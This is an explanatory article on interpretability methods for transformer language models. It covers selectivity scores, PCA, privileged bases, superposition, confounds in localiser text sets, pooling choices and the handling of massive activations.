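# Finding specialised units and dominant directions in transformer activations

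## Units, directions and what "specialised" can mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including those used in ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and updates those numbers layer by layer to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed.

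Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's activations and weights to explain how it produces its behaviour. Two of the field's simplest tools are older than transformers. Selectivity scores, which come from neuroscience, pick out single coordinates, or units, that respond more strongly to one kind of input than to others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Both tools need little more than recorded activations. Some unit always scores highest and some direction always has the most variance, so most of the difficulty lies in working out whether the result means anything.

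### One token through one block

Llama 3 8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, is a convenient example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, or blocks, and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each block adds two vectors to the token's vector.

Attention comes first. Each of the block's 32 attention heads compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) comes second and works on every token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix that brings it back down to 4,096. (Llama's variant, SwiGLU, makes two expanded vectors, passes one of them through the nonlinearity and multiplies the two together entry by entry.)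 The 14,336 numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the block as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the token's vector after block l. This running vector is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds to it, so its value at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have contributed so far.

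A unit is one coordinate of the activations at one of these sites, and the number of units depends on the site.

| Recording site | Units per block | Units in 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Block output (residual stream) | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| MLP output | 4,096 | 131,072 |

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched block outputs for units that respond to language. For a model of this size, they searched the 131,072 units in the first row, and the top 1% is about 1,311 units. Other researchers search the MLP neurons, where 1% would be about 4,588, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable. The 131,072 units are also not fully separate, because coordinate 17 after block 10 is its value after block 9 plus whatever block 10 added.

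### Directions

A direction is a weighted combination of units, with weights whose squares sum to 1. Suppose a layer has only two units, and their activations are (3, 4) for code and (4, −3) for legal text. Unit 1 doesn't look specialised, because its activations for the two kinds of text are similar. The direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for code and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for legal text. It responds only to code, while each unit alone responds to both.

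If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (0.8, −0.6), the same two texts have the coordinates (5, 0) and (0, 5). The layer now has one perfect code unit and one perfect law unit, although only the axes used to describe its activations have changed. So searching for specialised single units makes sense only to the extent that the model's own axes are special in some way.

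### Where the axes mean something

In the MLP, the axes are special by construction, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, the simplest nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the legal text's (4, −3) into (4, 0). In the turned axes the same point is (0, 5), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The choice of axes therefore changes what the network computes, and training can make use of that. Interpretability researchers call such axes privileged.

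Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP-output units, although only a single matrix multiplication separates the two sites. The paper attributes this gap to the neurons' privileged axes.

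Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the residual stream should have no privileged axes, because every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. If we rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into all those matrices, the model computes the same function with different coordinates. van Nierop (2024) works through the mathematics of this freedom in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* and finds that the usual way of writing a transformer's weights removes only part of it. If training picked its axes at random, a feature would spread over all the coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, so single units would be a poor place to look for features.

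Yet some axes stand out. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream dimensions in a typical layer produced outlier values. In large models, the most extreme outliers, called massive activations, are thousands of times the typical size. Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features lay in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should have a kurtosis of 3. The actual vectors had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

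Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Removing the axis-dependent part of the normalisation step left the outliers in place, which ruled out normalisation as the cause. Next they trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers' computations. These models performed as well as the original and their residual streams had no special axes, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to perform well. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause, though the team did not reach a firm conclusion.

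Adam scales each weight's update using that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, (1, 1) up to the learning rate. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (5, 0) and the step becomes (1, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam and several relatives depend on the axes in this way, while plain gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon do not. The proof concerns rotations inside pairs of multiplied weight matrices, so it supports the suspicion that Adam creates privileged axes in the residual stream but doesn't settle it. Two experiments provide more direct evidence. The LessWrong post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes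 a 12-million-parameter language model that developed no privileged axes in its residual stream when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that works in rotated axes, and this nearly eliminated the outliers. Adam therefore seems to be the cause, at least at the scales these experiments covered. If so, a residual-stream unit is special partly because of how the model was trained, and it need not have any recognisable meaning.

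### Superposition

Even privileged axes do not guarantee one meaning per unit. A feature is a concept that the model represents, together with the direction that carries it. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so three features cannot all be read without interference. If the three are 120 degrees apart and only the second is active, at strength 1, reading off the first gives −0.5 instead of 0. In thousands of dimensions this interference can be small, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. It does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

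The drawback is that most features no longer have a unit to themselves. A neuron that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found such neurons repeatedly. This makes selectivity hard to score, because a unit that responds to code but not to law may also respond to something the test left out, such as chess notation.

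How far superposition explains polysemantic neurons is still in dispute. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much of the apparent mixing comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns, in which case the meanings would be more closely related than they look. Model design also affects polysemanticity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that lets only a few neurons per MLP be active at a time, and most of its neurons have a single clear meaning. In ordinary models, Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect and found that about 200 MLP neurons accounted almost completely for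 the choice of verb form. That matched the compactness of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks meant to undo superposition. Verb agreement is a narrow test, but the result makes it hard to dismiss single neurons as units of analysis on principle.

### Three claims in one word

When a researcher calls a unit "specialised for code", the word can carry three claims.

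"Specialised" can mean that a unit responds selectively, for example by activating more strongly on code than on other text. The evidence comes from comparing the unit's activations on different sets of inputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an influential study of image classifiers, used an index that runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activity on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one class. A claim of selectivity is always relative to the inputs compared.

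"Specialised" can mean that someone can read the domain from the activations. The evidence for this comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations and tested on new texts. A probe can succeed even when no single unit is selective, because it can combine units. It can also succeed by relying on a correlated feature. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies on which words are present, since certain words tend to occur in certain categories. Similarly, a probe for code could rely on curly brackets.

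"Specialised" can also mean that the model needs the unit for a particular domain. Only an intervention can show this. The test is to switch the unit off and compare the damage in that domain with the damage in other domains, and with the effect of switching off other units. A unit whose removal badly damages performance in every domain is not specialised. The distinction between damage to one domain and damage overall largely explains an old disagreement. The 2018 study found that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance for overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing a highly selective unit can badly damage the recognition of a specific class. Both can be true, because a model tested on a thousand equally common classes could lose all ability to recognise one of them while its overall accuracy fell by only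 a tenth of a percentage point.

Philosophers also distinguish between information a system contains and information it uses. Under Harding's criteria, as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in it. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that, in brains, information that never reaches the rest of the system does not help explain behaviour.

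Experiments have found cases where one of the three claims holds and another fails. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected the units that responded most to reasoning about other minds or to hard arithmetic, and found that removing them did no more damage than removing random ones. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the correct answer from the final layer on 74% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), altering features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. At some positions in the middle layers, swapping the activations changed the model's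 answer even though probes found little information about the count there.

Units that are selective for a function are sometimes also necessary for it. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the units most selective for language severely impaired the models' language ability, while removing random units barely affected it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers instead of by selectivity. Disabling those neurons hurt tasks in the same domain about ten times as much as tasks in other domains. This is good evidence that tasks in that domain depend on those neurons, but it leaves open whether the neurons are also selective for the domain.

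### Two families of methods

In selectivity methods, the researcher chooses a domain, collects texts from it and a matched set from outside it, and records every unit's activation on both. The researcher then scores each unit by the difference and uses a statistical test to decide which differences exceed chance. Neuroscientists call such a pair of input sets a localiser and use it to find, for instance, brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. These methods can find only differences between the sets the researcher chose to contrast. They also assume that the model's axes are the right units to test, which is easier to defend for MLP neurons than for the residual stream. Their results directly support the first claim, that a unit responds selectively.

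PCA takes unlabelled activations from a body of text and returns directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation lies along each. Rotating the axes only rotates these directions with them, so PCA suits the residual stream, where the axes are partly arbitrary. It cannot give every feature its own component if the model has more features than dimensions, and it does not identify what the directions represent. A direction with large variance also doesn't necessarily play a large role in the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined eighteen models and found that the direction that most directly raises the score of the predicted token is almost at right angles to the main axes of variance.

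## Choosing the texts and recording the activations

Any difference between the two sets of texts in a localiser can produce a high selectivity score. Python files and court judgments differ in domain, but also in indentation, line breaks, brackets, sentence length and the share of rare tokens, so a unit that responds to indentation would be labelled a code unit. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of texts, where in the model the activations are recorded, and how a long text is reduced to one number per unit.

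### Contrasts and their confounds

Topic words are the most obvious confound. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) looked for units that detect a word used in a particular sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder. For 1,344 concepts, the comparison sentences lacked the word, so a unit could succeed just by detecting it. For another 297, the comparison sentences used the same word in a different sense. In RoBERTa-large, an older text-encoding model, almost every concept in the first group had a good detector unit, but many in the second group had none.

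The format of the texts also affects which units are found. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the most important neurons for several domains in six models. Two samples from the same domain in the same format shared on average 61% of these neurons for open-ended text and 67% for multiple-choice questions. When the domain stayed the same but the format changed, the overlap fell to 35%. The texts in the two formats also came from different datasets, which may explain part of the drop. Still, anyone who compares medical exam questions with ordinary conversation will find many units that respond to exam questions in general.

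One check is to keep the content and change only the format. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size by writing the same number as "17" and as "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the responses to the two formats correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So these neurons respond partly to the number itself and partly to how it is written.

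A stronger remedy is to build matched pairs. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) does this for seven of its 17 concepts, including hedging and causation. Simple rules removed or replaced the marker words in a passage, and the two versions could differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten concepts, the comparison passages came from different sources. The six concepts that were easiest to detect, such as academic tone and code documentation, were all among these ten. The five hardest all had rewritten comparison passages, and probes barely beat chance on them. Tone may be easier to detect than causation, but differences between the sources could also explain the gap, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

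Even a minimal pair changes something besides the property of interest. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical variants, using 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. As a control, they replaced nouns or verbs in the grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped 13% with the agreement units. They note that units for different types of agreement overlap somewhat more, at 15% to 23%, and conclude that the agreement units mainly track syntax. But agreement units overlap less with units for other grammatical phenomena (6% to 8%) than with those for word swaps, so some of them probably just respond to a changed noun or verb.

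Some domains have their own vocabulary, such as the words for people and feelings in stories about social reasoning, and no pairing removes it completely. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2 they found a division between language and everything else, but none between kinds of reasoning. Shared vocabulary alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the finer division in the stronger models.

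### Three localisers from neuroscience

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted three localisers from brain imaging, and Jamaa and colleagues reused the last two.

| Localiser | Target texts | Control texts | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 240 sentences of 12 words | 240 strings of 12 non-words | Token frequency, broken-up words |
| Theory of mind (reasoning about other minds) | 10 stories about a false belief | 10 stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign | People, mental-state words |
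| Demanding reasoning | 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 | 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20 | Size of the numbers, number of digits |

A typical target sentence in the language localiser is "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" (*Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers*, 2023). A control string begins "redention zood cre" (*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, 2025). The two are equally long to a human reader, but a tokeniser breaks unfamiliar words into several pieces, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut all texts off at 12 tokens. This makes the lengths equal, but a control string may end in the middle of a non-word.

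The language contrast also removes both familiar words and grammar. Neuroscientists separate the two by adding scrambled real words, which keep the vocabulary, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their selected units on both, as well as on arithmetic, C++ code and random characters. Without such conditions, a unit that responds to any common token would be hard to tell from a language unit.

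The theory-of-mind localiser is better matched in one respect. Both kinds of story involve out-of-date information, so tracking a change in the world is not enough to tell them apart. But only the belief stories need a person in them, so the localiser could select a unit that merely responds to people. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used GPT-5 to write 100 new items per condition and included a control condition that describes people without requiring any reasoning about their minds. Their stricter selection rule ranks a unit by its weakest result across all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. In another of their localisers, target and control share the same story and differ only in the final statement and its answer options. For example, Ben rejects an offer of one euro that a computer glitch has distorted, and the model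 has to complete a statement about either what Ben believes or how much money he now has.

The arithmetic localiser has the most serious confound, which is the size of the numbers. Wu and colleagues found neurons that track number size in all 17 models they examined. Such neurons could easily score high when large sums are compared with small ones, whether or not they help with the calculation. It is also doubtful that sums that are harder for people are much harder for a current model. A better comparison would keep the numbers about the same size and vary whether the sum requires carrying, as in 147 + 136 against 142 + 136.

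Jamaa and colleagues recommend adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about someone's pain and 48 versions with the pain removed, and keeping only the units that respond in both contrasts.

### Where to record

Block outputs are the most common place to record activations in work that borrows from neuroscience. They combine the outputs of attention and the MLPs, but their axes are partly arbitrary. Jamaa and colleagues also suspect that these outputs are too coarse for studying mathematical and social reasoning, and suggest recording inside the block.

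Suau and colleagues provide some direct evidence for choosing MLP neurons. In GPT-2 large, the layer that expands the vector inside the MLP had good detector units for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layer, and more than 10 times as many as the layers that project back down. The expanding MLP layer has four times as many units as a projection layer, so it is more likely to contain a good detector, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

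"MLP activation" is ambiguous in models like Llama, which multiply two expanded vectors. Wu and colleagues recorded the product, which is the input to the matrix that returns the vector to its original size. So did Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. The product is a sensible default because it is what the neuron passes on. The neuron's effect on the residual stream also depends on its outgoing weights, so Zhou and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector.

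Attention heads are a natural choice for studying which earlier tokens the model draws on. Each head in Llama 3 8B produces 128 numbers per token, so the researcher has to score a group of coordinates instead of one. Agarwal describes Inference-Time Intervention, a method that ranks heads by how well a probe can read a concept from them, which is not the same as ranking them by selectivity.

Activations can also be recorded in mixture-of-experts models, where each block has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per block with 768 neurons each, and uses eight experts per token. Experts are easy to study because the router's choices are explicit, but frequent use doesn't make an expert specialised. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) therefore separates domain-specific tokens from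 common ones. If an expert is active on 20% of a domain's tokens, and 70% of the tokens it handles are domain-specific and 30% common, it scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. An expert that is active on half the tokens but handles equal numbers of both kinds scores zero.

Whole experts are probably too coarse a unit for many purposes. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons for a domain, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held 53% to 84% of them, so experts do matter. But at a selection rate of 6.25%, the neurons selected for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 22 to 40 percentage points more than the number selected in each expert would predict, which shows that routing statistics miss domain structure inside the experts.

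### From many tokens to one number

A text of T tokens gives each unit T activations, a₁ to a_T. Pooling turns them into one number:

- last token: a_T
- mean: (a₁ + … + a_T) / T
- maximum: the largest of a₁, …, a_T

Suppose we record two units on code and legal texts, each 200 tokens long. Each code text contains the word "import" once, somewhere in the middle, and the legal texts happen not to contain it. The first unit has an activation of 10 on "import" and about 0.5 on other tokens, with chance peaks of about 2. The second unit also averages 0.5 on legal text, but its activation is 0.4 higher on every token of code.

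| Pooling | Keyword unit, code / law | Diffuse unit, code / law |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.5 / 0.5 | about 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.50 |
| Maximum | 10 / 2 | 2.4 / 2 |

If the averages of individual texts typically vary by 0.2, the keyword unit's difference under the mean is only a quarter of that variation, so the unit looks inert. Under the maximum, it looks like an excellent code unit. The unit does respond strongly to something in the code texts, but calling it a code unit would be a mistake, as a few legal texts about import duties would reveal.

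The maximum also depends on text length, because a longer text has more chances of a high value, although Suau and colleagues chose it to make their results independent of sentence length. If a unit exceeds some threshold on a random 1% of tokens, its maximum exceeds that threshold in 18% of 20-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. A few very large activations can dominate the maximum and the mean, so researchers often remove certain tokens before computing either.

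The last token is attractive because, in models that process text from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. The model also computes its next output there. In a pilot experiment with multiple-choice questions, Armstrong and colleagues found that last-token activations grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by question content. They removed the answer options and averaged over all tokens instead.

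Comparisons of pooling rules have not found one that is clearly best. Agarwal tested 19 rules with probes and measured AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, while the last token averaged 0.764. The gap was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, 0.04 to 0.11. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. These studies used whole activation vectors, so their rankings may not apply to single units.

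It seems clear that a study should use one rule throughout for combining activations across tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted on last-token activations did worse in all six cases when scored by the maximum over tokens, losing up to 0.10 AUROC. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for their language localiser and the mean for their other two localisers, which makes differences between the three harder to interpret.

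Researchers can also skip pooling and keep every token. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) takes the highest activations of a group of neurons and compares each document type's share of those activations with its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of the tokens but 40% of the top activations, it is over-represented by a factor of four. Keeping every token shows which tokens activate a unit, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

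### How many texts, and from how many sources

These studies use between ten and about a thousand texts per condition. Ten is very few for ranking 100,000 or more units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found their theory-of-mind units scattered across more layers than their other units, and suggested that the small number of stories might be the reason. Larger samples reduce this noise, and testing the selected units on new texts helps measure how much remains. When Wu and colleagues tested their most concept-selective neurons on new items, the gap between texts with the concept and other texts fell from about six standard deviations to about two.

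For a claim about a domain, the number of independent sources matters at least as much as the number of texts. Armstrong and colleagues took all their English from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and all their code from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A neuron that activates more strongly on their English texts could be responding to English or to encyclopaedic writing, and more Wikipedia articles would not show which.

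Agarwal required at least three source domains per concept, and Zhou and colleagues drew most of their domains from two or three datasets. But different datasets can share an origin. MetaMathQA, one of Zhou and colleagues' three sets of open-ended maths problems, consists largely of reworked problems from the other two. Zhou and colleagues also drew both halves of each domain's sample from the same mix of datasets, so the agreement between the halves doesn't show that the same neurons would be found using a new source. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this more directly for two kinds of grammatical phenomena by comparing the units from their automatically generated sentences with units from benchmarks that other researchers had built in other ways, and found significant overlap.

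### What to report

Small differences in any of these choices can change which units come out on top. To repeat an analysis, other researchers need at least:

- **The texts:** the exact texts, or the datasets with the number taken from each and the random seed, plus the rules for matching, shortening and excluding texts.
- **The prompt:** any instructions, answer options and chat formatting around the text. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, specify raw text without a chat template, cut off at 2,048 tokens.
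- **The model:** the exact version, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, its tokeniser and its numerical precision.
- **The site:** the layers and the exact point in the computation, such as "input to the MLP's down-projection".
- **The pooling:** the rule, the tokens left out, and whether the analysis uses absolute values. The order matters as well: activations of 3 and −3 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 3. If the software pads short texts to a common length, the report should also confirm that "last token" means the last real one.

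## Dealing with the few enormous activation values

Massive activations, the few extreme values in the residual stream, can create a dominant direction unrelated to the texts' content. They can also make a unit look selective for a domain when the texts differ only in length or punctuation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined an activation as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output.

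### Where they sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues found at most four massive activations among the about 40,000 that each layer of Llama 2 7B outputs for a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, where a dimension is the same unit in every block. They occurred only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they occurred only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B they also occurred at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

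The dimensions with enormous activations differ from model to model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists 447, 378 and 138 for GPT-2. The token with the largest activation can also change from one layer to the next. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens more often in models that mix standard attention with linear attention, which needs less compute, than in standard models.

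Massive activations are different from "outlier features", which are dimensions with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these dimensions had massive activations. Removing a few tokens therefore deals with massive activations but not with outlier features.

### How a model produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the enormous values through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early layers write them into the residual stream, where they stay almost unchanged until a few late layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second block's MLP writes them and the 31st block's MLP cancels them.

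These MLPs can produce such large values because they multiply two expanded vectors together. For the tokens concerned, the nonlinearity changes almost nothing, so each output is roughly a quadratic function of the input. In the affected dimensions, a single direction s dominates this function:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalised vector and λ is a large constant. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, so (s · h)² is d times the squared cosine of the angle between s and h. With d = 4,096, the output is 4,096λ when h points exactly along s, but only λ when the cosine is 1/64, which is typical of random vectors. The affected dimensions spike together and in fixed proportions because they have nearly the same s.

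The first token lines up with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. All its attention weight falls on itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text and moves its vector towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.77% of the tokens produced massive activations. Full stops and line breaks are affected similarly because early attention heads give much of their weight to the delimiter itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) also traces the values at the first position to attention that concentrates on the token itself.

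Researchers still disagree about the details of how these extreme values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces them to one layer, where the normalisation and MLP weights act together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier that year holds for only a few models, and proposes that one channel triggers the extreme output when its value passes a threshold. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows the values through training and supports the view, consistent with the evidence about Adam, that the optimiser rather than the architecture makes outliers line up with single axes.

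Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If two or three entries are in the thousands, they make up nearly all of that length, so all such tokens end up with almost the same vector. Attention heads can learn to match this vector. This is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, and the head can put surplus weight on the sink.

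Trained models depend heavily on these constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set these activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. So the model needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

A transformer can work without these enormous values if it is trained differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and one change to the normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. The changed model predicted text slightly better than the original and still had attention sinks. It therefore seems that a common design produces the massive values as a by-product, and that the rest of the network then learns to rely on them.

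### What they do to variance and selectivity

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2, each with a variance of 1. If 1% of tokens instead have a value of 3,000 in one dimension, the variance of that dimension becomes about 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100, while the other 767 dimensions have a total variance of 767. The affected dimension therefore holds 99.1% of the variance. Even if only one token in 1,000 had the extreme value, the share would be 92%. PCA's first principal component (PC1) would point almost exactly along this dimension and mostly separate the affected tokens from all others.

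Extreme values also distort selectivity scores, but in a different way. Suppose a dimension has a value of 3,000 at the first token of every text, and legal texts are 100 tokens long while code texts are 200. With mean pooling, the first token alone adds 30 to the average for law and 15 to the average for code, so the dimension looks twice as active on law. With maximum pooling, every text scores 3,000, which hides any real difference on ordinary tokens. Punctuation can also affect the scores. In Llama 2 7B, a text with no full stop or line break has two massive activations instead of four.

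Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's explained variance, its share of the total, in the middle layer of several models. They then refitted PC1 without the first position, and again without any special tokens, such as the marker that many tokenisers place at the beginning of a text. These are their results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
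|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual opening marker. It barely helps in Pythia or Qwen, where other tokens must also have extreme values. In Llama without the marker, dropping the first position still leaves PC1 with 91% of the variance, presumably because tokens later in the text then have massive activations too.

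Training creates this dominance. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% after the fourth block and 45% after the eleventh. In randomly initialised copies of the model, PC1 never explains much more than 5%.

A dominant PC1 can also make a poor method look good. Sparse autoencoders, the networks meant to undo superposition, rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Both figures are correct because the variance outside PC1 is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is 0.04%. The features that looked most important were also unreliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from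 a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

### Comparing the remedies

The middle column below shows the affected dimension's share of the variance after each remedy in the 768-dimension example. An equal share would be 0.13%.

| Remedy | Share left | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the affected tokens | 0.13% | Content at those tokens, such as punctuation in code |
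| Leave out the affected dimension | 0% | Its ordinary activity at all other tokens |
| Divide each dimension by its standard deviation | 0.13% | Most of that same ordinary activity, and real differences in scale between dimensions |
| Divide each token's vector by its length | 1.1% | Differences in length between tokens |
| Project out PC1 | About 0% | Anything else that varies along PC1 |

**Dropping tokens** works best when the rule is based on the tokens' activations instead of their position. For Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every token whose vector was more than ten times the median length. In one middle layer, this removed 0.82% of tokens and cut PC1's share from 99.10% to 2.54%. Cut-offs of five and twenty times the median gave the same result there. But in a late layer, the cut-off of twenty removed nothing and PC1's share was still 75%, so researchers need to check the cut-off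 at every layer. They should also report how many tokens each domain loses, since a filter that removes more tokens from code than from law creates a new difference between the two sets.

Results from filtered data apply only to the tokens that remain. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on filtered activations and then tested them on all tokens, the reconstruction errors were enormous.

**Leaving out dimensions** keeps every token, but it requires a separate list for each model and rules out finding anything the omitted dimensions do on ordinary text. A related remedy, used in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), is to hold the extreme dimensions at a fixed value taken from the corpus. The paper describes the effect as mainly removing a nuisance term.

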